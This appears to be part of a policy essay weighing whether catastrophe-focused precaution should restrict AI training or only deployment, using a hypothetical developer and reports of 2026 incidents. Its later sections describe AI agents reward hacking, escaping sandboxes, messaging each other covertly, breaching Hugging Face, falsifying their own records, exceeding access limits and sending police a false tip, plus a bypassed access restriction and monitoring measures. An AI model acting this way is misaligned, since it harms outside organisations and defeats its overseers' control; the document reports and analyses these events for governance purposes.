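The obvious weakness of a budget is that it needs numbers. Gardiner's principle is meant for situations where nobody has reliable probabilities, and it is hard to imagine a test that could distinguish a 0.005% risk of catastrophe from a 0.1% risk. The total would also be somewhat arbitrary. The philosopher Christian Munthe makes this complaint in *The Black Hole Challenge* (2019) about proposals to ignore risks below some cut-off. Courts and drug regulators also need conventions about when they know enough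 to decide. Munthe accepts such conventions for ordinary risks, even if nobody can justify the exact line, because at some point deciding matters more than further certainty. But for existential risks the stakes are so high that there never seems to be a good point to stop investigating.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive the correct budget from an ethical theory, but it should worry officials less. They have to set some limit, and an arbitrary total seems better than a rule that permits all 200 decisions.

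### When one act makes another possible

The 200 decisions carry separate risks that add up. Training and release are more closely connected, because Larkfield can't release Heron without training it first. Suppose training and storing Heron carries a 0.1% risk, while rushing it to release would bring the total to 3%. Someone has to decide whether the risk of a rushed release counts against the decision to train.

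Philosophers have discussed this kind of question for decades, often using the example of an unreliable academic. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 version, someone asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Nobody is better suited to the job and he has time for it, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. The second best is that he declines, and the worst is that he accepts and never writes it. He could write the review, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off.

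Actualists think Procrastinate should decline. In its simple form, as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), actualism holds that a person ought to do something if she can do it and the outcome would be better than if she did anything else. Possibilists think he should accept, because they hold that a person ought to do something if it is part of the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. Both sides agree that Procrastinate could write the review but wouldn't. They disagree about which of these facts determines what he ought to do.

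The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. If somebody's life depended on the review, possibilists would still have to say that Procrastinate ought to accept, even though he would then fail to write it. They usually reply that he also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write the review. Actualism seems to let people off too easily, since Procrastinate escapes a duty merely by being the sort of person who wouldn't carry it out. It also has ugly implications. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, but actualists have to say that he ought to kill someone today.

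*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, distinguishing between evaluating options and selecting the right set of options to evaluate. If the options are accepting and declining, Procrastinate ought to decline, because he would accept but fail to write the review. If the options are whole courses of action, he ought to accept and write it. This looks like a contradiction, since he can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their answer that Procrastinate can still do everything he ought. If he did accept and write the review, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write it, so he would no longer have the obligation to decline.

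This is Vredenburgh's problem again, with two acts instead of 200. The answer depends on whether we judge the first step or the whole course of action, and we need some further reason to choose between them.

### A developer that could keep its model locked up

Philosophers don't appear to have applied this dispute to AI developers, so the following application is this report's own. Suppose Larkfield's best option is to train Heron, keep the weights secure while researchers study them, and release the model only once it is safe. The second-best option is not to train Heron. The worst is to train it and then rush its release because a rival is about to release a similar model. Larkfield's executives could choose not to rush, but under competition they probably will.

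Possibilists would say that Larkfield ought to train Heron and keep it locked up, and therefore ought to train Heron. Actualists would say that it ought not to train Heron. The earlier requirement is already actualist, because under it "train the model and destroy it if it fails a test" counts as an option only if the company would actually destroy the model.

Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to expect Larkfield to give in. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he argues that AI systems will demonstrate their usefulness during training and testing, making it increasingly hard to resist deploying them, especially when developers are competing. He imagines chimpanzees that could rapidly design a vaccine, and thinks there would be strong pressure to use them in a pandemic. His argument is about incentives, and he doesn't measure how often companies give in. OpenAI waited six months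 before releasing GPT-4, which suggests that companies don't always rush.

The word "probably" complicates things, because most writers on Procrastinate assume there is a definite fact about what he would do. *Probabilism* proposes a third view that allows for an open future. A simple way to include the uncertainty is to average the risks, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If the risk is 0.1% when Heron stays locked up and 3% when Larkfield rushes, and there is a 60% chance of rushing, then the decision to train carries a risk of about 1.8%, which is above the government's 1% limit. A possibilist, who counts only the best course open to Larkfield, would use the 0.1% figure, and the training run would easily pass. On the averaging approach, Larkfield would have to be at least 69% sure of its own restraint for the run to pass.

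The complaint that actualism excuses people too easily has less force here, because Procrastinate's unreliability saves him work, whereas Larkfield's would require it to give up a model it wants to build. The murderer example is more worrying. An executive might similarly argue that Larkfield ought to release Heron now because it will otherwise release something more dangerous next year. If that prediction were correct, a simple actualist would have to agree, even though Larkfield could refrain from both releases. A developer who reasons this way should be suspicious of predictions about its own behavior that support what it already wants to do.

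Possibilism can also excuse too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Apathetic Andy, who will give money to charity tomorrow only if he reads the philosopher Peter Singer tonight. Andy could play video games tonight and still give the money, although he wouldn't. Possibilism permits the video games because playing them and then giving is one of the best courses open to him. By the same reasoning, Larkfield wouldn't need to give an outside body a veto over Heron's release, because it could behave just as well without one. Actualists would say Larkfield ought to arrange the veto if nothing else would prevent the release.

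A view called securitism is more helpful here. Securitists ask which courses of action a person can secure now by forming the right intentions, and treat the rest of her future conduct as fixed, as if it were somebody else's. Training Heron and locking it up is therefore a real option if Larkfield's board can resolve in January to keep it locked up and would stick to that. If the board would abandon the resolution in September whatever it intended in January, that option isn't available, and the board would need to look at practical arrangements, such as who holds the keys and who could overrule the keyholders once a rival releases its model.

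Travis Timmerman prefers a hybrid that uses possibilism to judge which acts are right and actualism to make decisions. On this view, it would be wrong for Larkfield to rush Heron out, but its executives should still plan on the assumption that they might. A responsible company that planned this way would seem to forgo only some models it could have kept safe.

### Judging someone else's future conduct

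An official who decides whether to license Heron's training has to predict someone else's behaviour. Larkfield's board would be predicting its own decisions, so it is somewhat evasive for the board to say "we can't be trusted with this model" as though the outcome were outside its control.

Even a possibilist can accept that the official should rely on such predictions. Possibilism requires people to do the best they can, and the official can't make Larkfield's choices for it. Fred Feldman, who defends possibilism, gives the example of an ornery child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, he ought to turn right, but we shouldn't tell him to. Similarly, a possibilist official could believe that Larkfield ought to train Heron and keep it locked up, but still refuse the licence because Larkfield would rush the release.

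So a regulator has a stronger reason than a developer does to go by what the developer will actually do, and it can justify this without accepting actualism. It also acts for people who would bear the risk and never agreed to depend on Larkfield's self-control.

But the official needs to predict what Larkfield would do under the rules, not without them. Inspections, fines or a legal ban on releasing Heron without approval might change the company's behaviour enough to make training acceptable. A blanket refusal would also penalise companies that would have kept their word, and officials will often struggle to identify them. Officials could ask for commitments that a company can't easily reverse, such as letting an outside custodian control access to the weights.

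These measures bring back the original problem, because the official now has to predict her own conduct as well. She may approve training because she can block the release later. By September, Larkfield will have spent hundreds of millions of dollars, customers will be waiting, and a rival may already have released its model. If she would give in under that pressure, she is in Procrastinate's position too. Delay can make things worse because, as Cappelen and colleagues point out, AI becomes harder to get rid of as it spreads through the economy.

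All of this matters most if the danger comes mainly after training. If Heron could cause a catastrophe from inside its sandbox, the official would have to count that risk against the training run even if she were certain that Larkfield would keep the finished model secure and unreleased.

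## The case that catastrophe needs a deployment decision

Many people think that the danger from AI does come mainly after training, and some conclude that precaution should leave training alone. A full version of their argument has four premises:

1. Stored weights do nothing.
2. Every route to catastrophe passes through a decision to give the model users, tools or authority.
3. Developers or governments can put a separate gate before each of these decisions.
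4. Precaution should restrict the latest act whose restriction is enough to prevent the catastrophe, because people know more by then and lose fewer benefits.

If all four are true, precaution restricts deployments and not the training run.

"Deployment" has its wide sense here, so the argument would restrict Larkfield's internal use of Heron in June as well as the public release in October. Taken literally, it may also restrict some training, because Larkfield's engineers give Heron tools in April when they let it execute commands during reinforcement learning. Most supporters seem to have something later and more deliberate in mind, such as connecting a model to a company's payment system.

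### Support for looking at deployment

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to saying that every catastrophe needs a deployment decision. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they write that benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". They distinguish a model's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. They expect capabilities to grow indefinitely but think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

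They also expect organisations to give AI systems power gradually. In their example, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't accept the whole argument, though. They think precaution suits AI badly because risks are so hard to identify before deployment. They also oppose licences for building or distributing powerful models, which they think would concentrate the market and leave society relying on a few points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. But a supporter of catastrophe-focused precaution can accept their account of where the danger arises without sharing their preference for resilience.

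Their earlier essay, AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), explains why they would judge a model by its uses. A phishing email can be an ordinary email that asks the reader to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which isn't in the model's input, so the model can't distinguish a criminal's request from a marketing department's. They conclude that we usually can't say whether a model is safe without specifying a context. They limit this claim mainly to misuse and admit some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), seems right to argue that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that deciding which takes skill.

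*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety question. Safety engineers traditionally ask "downstream" questions about a particular use, such as whether a self-driving car is safe on certain roads at certain speeds. Researchers who study frontier AI tend to ask "upstream" questions about the model itself, such as whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. The case for restricting only deployments is stronger for downstream questions, because the answers vary with the use. A model able to evade control would have that ability in every use, including its tests.

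California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appealed to how AI systems are used when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have put duties on developers of large models and on the companies that supply their computing power. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill did not account for whether a system operates in high-risk environments or makes critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also thought that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

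Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His objection about size is a good argument against any rule that restricts training based on cost alone. His objection about high-risk environments is weaker for catastrophes, because a model could help someone make a pathogen in an ordinary chat window.

### Evidence that would refute the first two premises

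The first premise supports the conclusion only if Larkfield controls whether anyone runs Heron. A successful theft of a frontier model's weights would show that developers don't always have this control. Good evidence that no developer can keep out the most capable thieves would weaken the argument nearly as much.

A model's escape during training or testing would refute the second premise if the model could then do catastrophic harm. A harmless escape would be weaker evidence, because it would show that a model can get out before deployment but not that it can cause a catastrophe that way.

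Narayanan and Kapoor's version also depends on how cautiously people behave. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to them, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. It also disputes that we can rely on controlling AI systems without alignment (giving them the aims their developers intend). If companies routinely connected new models to important systems within days of finishing them, any resulting catastrophe would still follow a deployment decision. The premise would still be true, but the decision would offer very little protection.

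### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit a dangerous model to a few users, and that attempt is a good test of whether restricting access works.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

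The partners were supposed to use the model defensively, to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The model would be available to them through Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

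Anthropic described Mythos Preview as unreleased, but this was a small hosted release, and some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. It would probably count as deployment even under California's narrow definition, because the partners were using the model for real work. Anthropic therefore chose one deployment over another rather than withholding a finished model, and a developer can make that choice under the premise about separate gates.

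Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes how a handful of people in a private online forum got around the restriction on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026), also relying on Bloomberg, adds that one of them was an Anthropic contractor. The group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess the model's location. They reportedly still had access on 23 April, more than two weeks later, but had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

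How much this matters is unclear. The reports describe people using a hosted model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. Access by a few curious people is also much less dangerous than a general release. But if the restriction was meant to keep out everyone who might misuse the model, it failed on the first day, and it was mostly luck that the people who got through were harmless.

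The terms of access also changed quickly. Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable's safeguards pass queries on some risky topics to a weaker model, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, and it replaced Mythos Preview for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

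The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class with safeguards, and still can't use one without them. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later version that only vetted organisations can use, although it shares its underlying model with the publicly available Fable 5.2.

On 12 June, three days after Fable's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique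 had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

### How separate the gates are

Events in 2026 support the premise about separate gates. Anthropic gave the public and the vetted defenders different permissions for the same underlying model, and it withdrew a hosted release after it had reached the public.

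But the access controls were less precise than the decisions they were supposed to enforce. The government wanted to exclude foreign nationals, and Anthropic apparently had no quick way to do that without excluding Americans too. An official who plans to rely on precise restrictions should check in advance that the developer can apply them.

A more serious difficulty is that one release decision can affect another. Only safeguards separate Fable's users from abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations, so by releasing Fable, Anthropic accepted some risk that a sufficiently general jailbreak would give the public something close to Mythos. With open weights, releasing a model with safeguards is almost the same decision as releasing it without them, because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

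In the phishing example, Larkfield can decide who may use Heron and which tools to connect, but it can't make a separate decision about every email. It can do better by looking at an account's behaviour over time. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it is much easier for analysts to review hundreds of queries together after the event than for a model to judge each one as it arrives. But a review after the event may come too late to prevent catastrophic harm.

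Developers can therefore put reasonably effective checks on the major decisions about a hosted model, if they want to. Nobody forced Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview, and a company under more competitive pressure might have released it in April.

### Training as a way of finding out

The case for restricting only the latest step that would be enough to prevent catastrophe, here deployment, often relies on a comparison with ordinary products. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes the usual procedure before criticising it as a model for AI. A company develops a product, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. A car with a faulty brake line poses little danger to the public until it is on a public road, and regulators can keep it off the road without banning the building of cars.

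Larkfield can't test Heron in January, because Heron doesn't exist yet. If some models like Heron are dangerous and others aren't, a government that bans training has to treat them all as dangerous. If it allows training under guard, it can test each model and may then be able to block deployment of only the dangerous ones.

Suppose training Heron costs 10 and releasing a safe Heron is worth 100, but there is a 10% chance that Heron is dangerous, in which case releasing it would do 10,000 worth of damage. If Larkfield can't test Heron, it shouldn't train the model, because training and releasing it has an expected value of −920. If a test can always identify a dangerous model, Larkfield can train Heron and release it only if it passes, which has an expected value of 80.

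This resembles the forest survey, except that the planner could leave the trees standing while she waited for the results. Larkfield has to create the weights to get its information, and they might be stolen, or Heron might do harm during the tests. If an early disaster would also mean a loss of 10,000, then even with a perfect test, training is worthwhile only if the chance of such a disaster is below 0.8%. If training is completely safe, it is worthwhile only if the test catches more than 92% of dangerous models.

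Current tests are probably not that good. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate when the company validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made the original test far too easy.

Korzekwa also describes how Charles Ofria, a researcher studying simulated organisms, tried to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated the faster ones. The organisms evolved to recognise that environment and stop reproducing there.

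Fable's safeguards had much more testing. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to break them, and none found a jailbreak that worked broadly. The US government was still worried enough to suspend access three days after release. If Anthropic is right about how minor the flaws were, the testing may have been adequate and the government may have overreacted. Either way, the testing didn't settle whether the release was safe enough.

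The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that because tests are weak, governments should act earlier, by deciding which systems are too risky to develop and demanding guarantees of safety before development begins. This follows only if companies would trust a weak test and release the model, or if the model could do harm before release. If we can't tell whether a finished model is dangerous, it will presumably be even harder to tell before the model is built, so weak tests are primarily a reason to deploy less.

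The information argument also doesn't justify training the largest model a company can afford. Larkfield could learn a lot by training a smaller Heron first, or by pausing halfway to test a checkpoint. Either option would give it less information about the final model but would also create something less dangerous.

### The latest act that is enough

The premise about acting late requires that the restriction still be enough to prevent the catastrophe. Without this requirement, the fact that people know more later would favor waiting until after the catastrophe, when they know the most. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on which restrictions would be enough.

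The best argument for waiting until deployment to impose restrictions is that it preserves a model's benefits. A ban on training would have prevented Mythos Preview from finding a 27-year-old software flaw, which the maintainers have now fixed. By restricting access instead, Anthropic kept much of the defensive benefit while withholding the model from most potential attackers.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing "important but insufficient". Restricting access may help in the short run, but they think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so defenders gain only a little time. Technology companies can do a lot in nine weeks, but schools, hospitals and power grids, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider badly defended, probably can't.

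Their proposals also raise a problem for anyone who wants to restrict only deployment. After a model is released, someone planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials, and suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA. Email filters can also block phishing messages. If these later defences were enough, the premise would imply that precaution shouldn't restrict deployment either.

A supporter can reply that screening isn't enough for catastrophic harm, since one missed order might lead to a pandemic. That is a good reply, but the same standard then applies to deployment gates, and Anthropic's let through unauthorized access on its first day. If no single restriction is enough, the premise doesn't determine which act to restrict. It is sensible to combine several imperfect restrictions, some of which may have to apply to training.

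### Safety cases and early choices

Acting late also rules out some remedies, which is part of Feakins and colleagues' complaint about safety cases for frontier AI. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers in such industries develop them from the start of a project until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI framework by Clymer and colleagues, who deliberately concentrate on deployment decisions and note only that developers could adapt the framework to decide whether to continue training.

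They mention neglected choices such as changing how a model is trained so that it learns less about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Before developing a new kind of model, managers might also consider whether its reasoning would be harder for people to follow.

The complaint is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who use deployment as their main example but say that safety cases could also inform the decision to begin a training run. Still, their sample safety case shows why evidence from earlier stages matters. It treats a risk as unacceptable if an event that kills 1,000 people or more has at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening per year. Larkfield couldn't establish anything so precise just by testing a finished Heron, however long its testers worked.

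This doesn't mean that governments should forbid training. A regulator could keep its only veto for the release and still require Larkfield to explain in January how it chose its data. But a regulator that first looks at Heron in September has fewer remedies left. If testers discover that Heron can help make a pathogen, Larkfield can train it to refuse such requests, but anyone who obtains the weights may be able to undo that training. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which a few adversarial examples bypassed a model's safeguards for as little as $200. To remove the knowledge more thoroughly, Larkfield might have to filter its data and repeat ten weeks of pretraining.

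## Harm while a model is being trained and tested

The case for restricting only deployment assumes that Larkfield can train and test Heron without putting outsiders at much risk. This is nearly true of pretraining, when Heron only predicts text. If the engineers make a bad mistake at this stage, they will probably end up with a worse model, but nobody outside the company will notice.

### Acting for rewards

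In reinforcement learning, the model's commands run on real computers, and the sandbox has to keep them from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company disabled internet access for some tasks but let models install extra software through an internally hosted service. So a sandbox often has some connection to other computers.

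Engineers have to guard these connections many times. If one in a million of Amazon's 3.1 million sandboxes had let out an agent (a copy of a model using tools to work on a task), about three would have escaped.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model bad habits, because it rewards whatever scores well, including cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a large model on 80 real training environments (tasks with their own computer and scoring) where cheating could raise the score. In simulations afterwards, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It also gave advice on building bioweapons in order to satisfy a grader. The model's earlier version and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.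 Another language model made up the results of each action, so nothing real was at stake. Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause of such behaviour.

Milder versions of the problem had already appeared in Anthropic's ordinary training. In February 2026, its staff discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, they froze changes to their training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks.

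Pretraining contributes to the danger by giving a model much of the knowledge it later uses, including knowledge of software flaws. But it doesn't let the model act on that knowledge or reward it for breaking rules undetected. A developer could therefore complete pretraining safely and then encounter dangerous behavior in the first week of reinforcement learning, when the model's weights have barely changed.

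### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious known case began in May 2026, while OpenAI was training research models that it didn't plan to release. In many of the training environments, OpenAI had given agents no internet access and no way to communicate with each other. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent received a task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent kept trying, and tried unsuccessfully to get outside access. Within a week, agents were leaving each other messages.

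OpenAI later tested one of these models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

| Date | Stage | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Training | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed, but those who led the July response didn't grasp the significance |
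| 26–27 June | Testing | Took control of an internal service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| 4–7 July | Testing | Caused the service to fail | Staff took it offline, made fixes and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Testing | Regained internet access and breached Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July |
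| 19–21 July | Testing | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to connect the events on 20 July; it disclosed its role the next day |

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI reports that the attack did not affect its own customers' data or its products. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose model they were using (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

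OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights and delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI (2026) says in its first public statement and later updates that it also deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

The breach occurred during testing, but training seems to have contributed. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages and attempts to probe the limits of the environment became more frequent over a training run that helped produce the internal model. The training also reinforced some of this behaviour. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) suspects the key to what went wrong is that the trouble started during training. That seems plausible, although OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed.

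Two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated the July attack. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of those 700 were copies of the internal model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

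The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete within the rules, and they hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

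This is reassuring about the agents' aims in July, but it doesn't show what they would have done with other aims or greater abilities. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed not to cover whether the agents would have done something worse, how training had produced the behaviour, or how effective the safeguards were. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, and they admit they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

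### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the models had been told there was no connection.

The first search missed a fourth case, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found nothing else as severe. This is some evidence that its training runs were better contained than its partner's tests.

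In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported some less serious behaviour in tests and staff use. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, and worked around restrictions to reach data it wasn't supposed to have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

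In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic noticed two months later, according to *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

### From harm to catastrophe

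The Hugging Face breach refutes the claim that a model can't do harm before its release, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. It also counts against the claim in its wide sense, because nobody was using that model for real work. OpenAI had decided to let its agents use sealed computers, and a supporter of the claim could call that deployment, but then most reinforcement learning would be deployment too.

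The other incidents are weaker evidence on this point. The British testers chose to connect Mythos 5 to the internet. Anthropic's partner didn't choose to give the models internet access, but it left the connection open, so they didn't have to break out of anything.

None of this shows that a model could cause a catastrophe during training or testing. To do so, it would have to be capable of far more damage than breaking into a software company. However, the July agents found and combined previously unknown weaknesses, and OpenAI wrote in August that its upcoming Astra models might have "cyber-critical capabilities". An agent looking for test answers could also cause a catastrophe by accidentally disabling something important, but the accident would have to be enormous.

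The model would also need access to something whose failure or misuse would be catastrophic, such as a power grid or a supplier of dangerous biological materials. The July agents gained access to a company that many AI developers depend on. They were looking for clues about their test, but an agent with hostile aims might have tried to use that access against those developers.

Another hurdle for a model is surviving a shutdown, which would require getting its weights running on computers that its developer doesn't control. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and their activity against Hugging Face fell sharply by the morning of 12 July, partly because many of their runs had ended. But harmful behaviour can outlast any one agent. OpenAI's fixes in early July erased the agents' messages, but within days new agents had found another way to communicate. These were copies of a model that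 had been in training while the earlier messages were circulating.

Late detection is the condition that companies have come closest to meeting. Agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, but OpenAI didn't connect the events until eight weeks later. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack also falsified parts of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. Those examples were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

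Multiplying separate probabilities for these four conditions would give a wrong estimate of the risk, because a model capable enough to do catastrophic damage would probably also be better at extending its reach, copying itself and avoiding detection. Sandbox failures aren't independent either, since an agent that found a way out could tell hundreds of others.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written for Planned Obsolescence by one of the investigators in a personal capacity, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and suggests it might be the last. This seems too pessimistic if companies improve their monitoring. But the July agents were easy to notice, and we can't count on that with a more dangerous model.

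### The lowered safeguards

Testers had switched off important safeguards, and there is good evidence that these incidents therefore reveal little about models under normal conditions. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tests by a factor of more than 100.

Testers lower safeguards to learn what a model could do without them. If Heron refuses every request to attack a computer, its testers still don't know what it could do for a thief who had removed the refusals. Larkfield needs to know that before deciding how carefully to guard the weights or whom to give access. People who would restrict only deployment rely on such tests to tell safe models from dangerous ones, so they can't set aside harm during testing as a special case.

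But measuring full capability doesn't require lowering every safeguard. Refusals hide what a model can do, but a monitor that stops an agent after it leaves its assigned environment preserves most of the measurement. OpenAI already used software to monitor models' written reasoning in many training runs, but didn't use it in the July tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate, made in August, may be somewhat generous because OpenAI by then knew what to look for.

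Even a day's warning helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had received an alert and traced it to the test, but the test continued.

Monitoring is harder to use during training. If the software penalises Heron whenever a monitor catches it cheating, Heron may learn to avoid the monitor rather than stop cheating. Anthropic modified its monitor for reinforcement learning to avoid giving models this incentive. Some safeguards may also not exist yet, because developers use later training to teach models when to refuse or stop.

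### Forbidding the run or setting conditions

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded by pausing some work and attaching conditions to the rest. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold while smaller ones continued. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and resumed most of them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that neither company is stopping.

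Anthropic asks outside testers to keep cybersecurity tests off the internet by default and to check the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks that each prompt tell the model what is off limits, and that a monitor end any run that crosses those limits. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

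Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable in principle. This is probably the easiest condition to meet, and it might have made a large difference in July. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The condition has a drawback, because testers who want to find the limits of a very capable model need tasks that nobody has solved yet.

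This favours conditions over a ban. The July breach depended on the network connections, the missing monitors and the decision to continue after an alert, and OpenAI could have changed any of them without giving up the model. A ban on pretraining would also have prevented the breach, but it would have prevented everything else the model might have been used for. Forbidding risky tests while allowing training would be even worse, because Larkfield would then finish Heron without knowing what it could do.

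The best argument for a ban is that containment has already failed when its designers thought it adequate. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident. It made further fixes on 5 and 6 July, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI was able to learn from that failure because the damage was limited. If a single escape could be catastrophic, conditions that only make escape unlikely might not be enough. It would then be reasonable to forbid the reinforcement learning run until developers had better containment.

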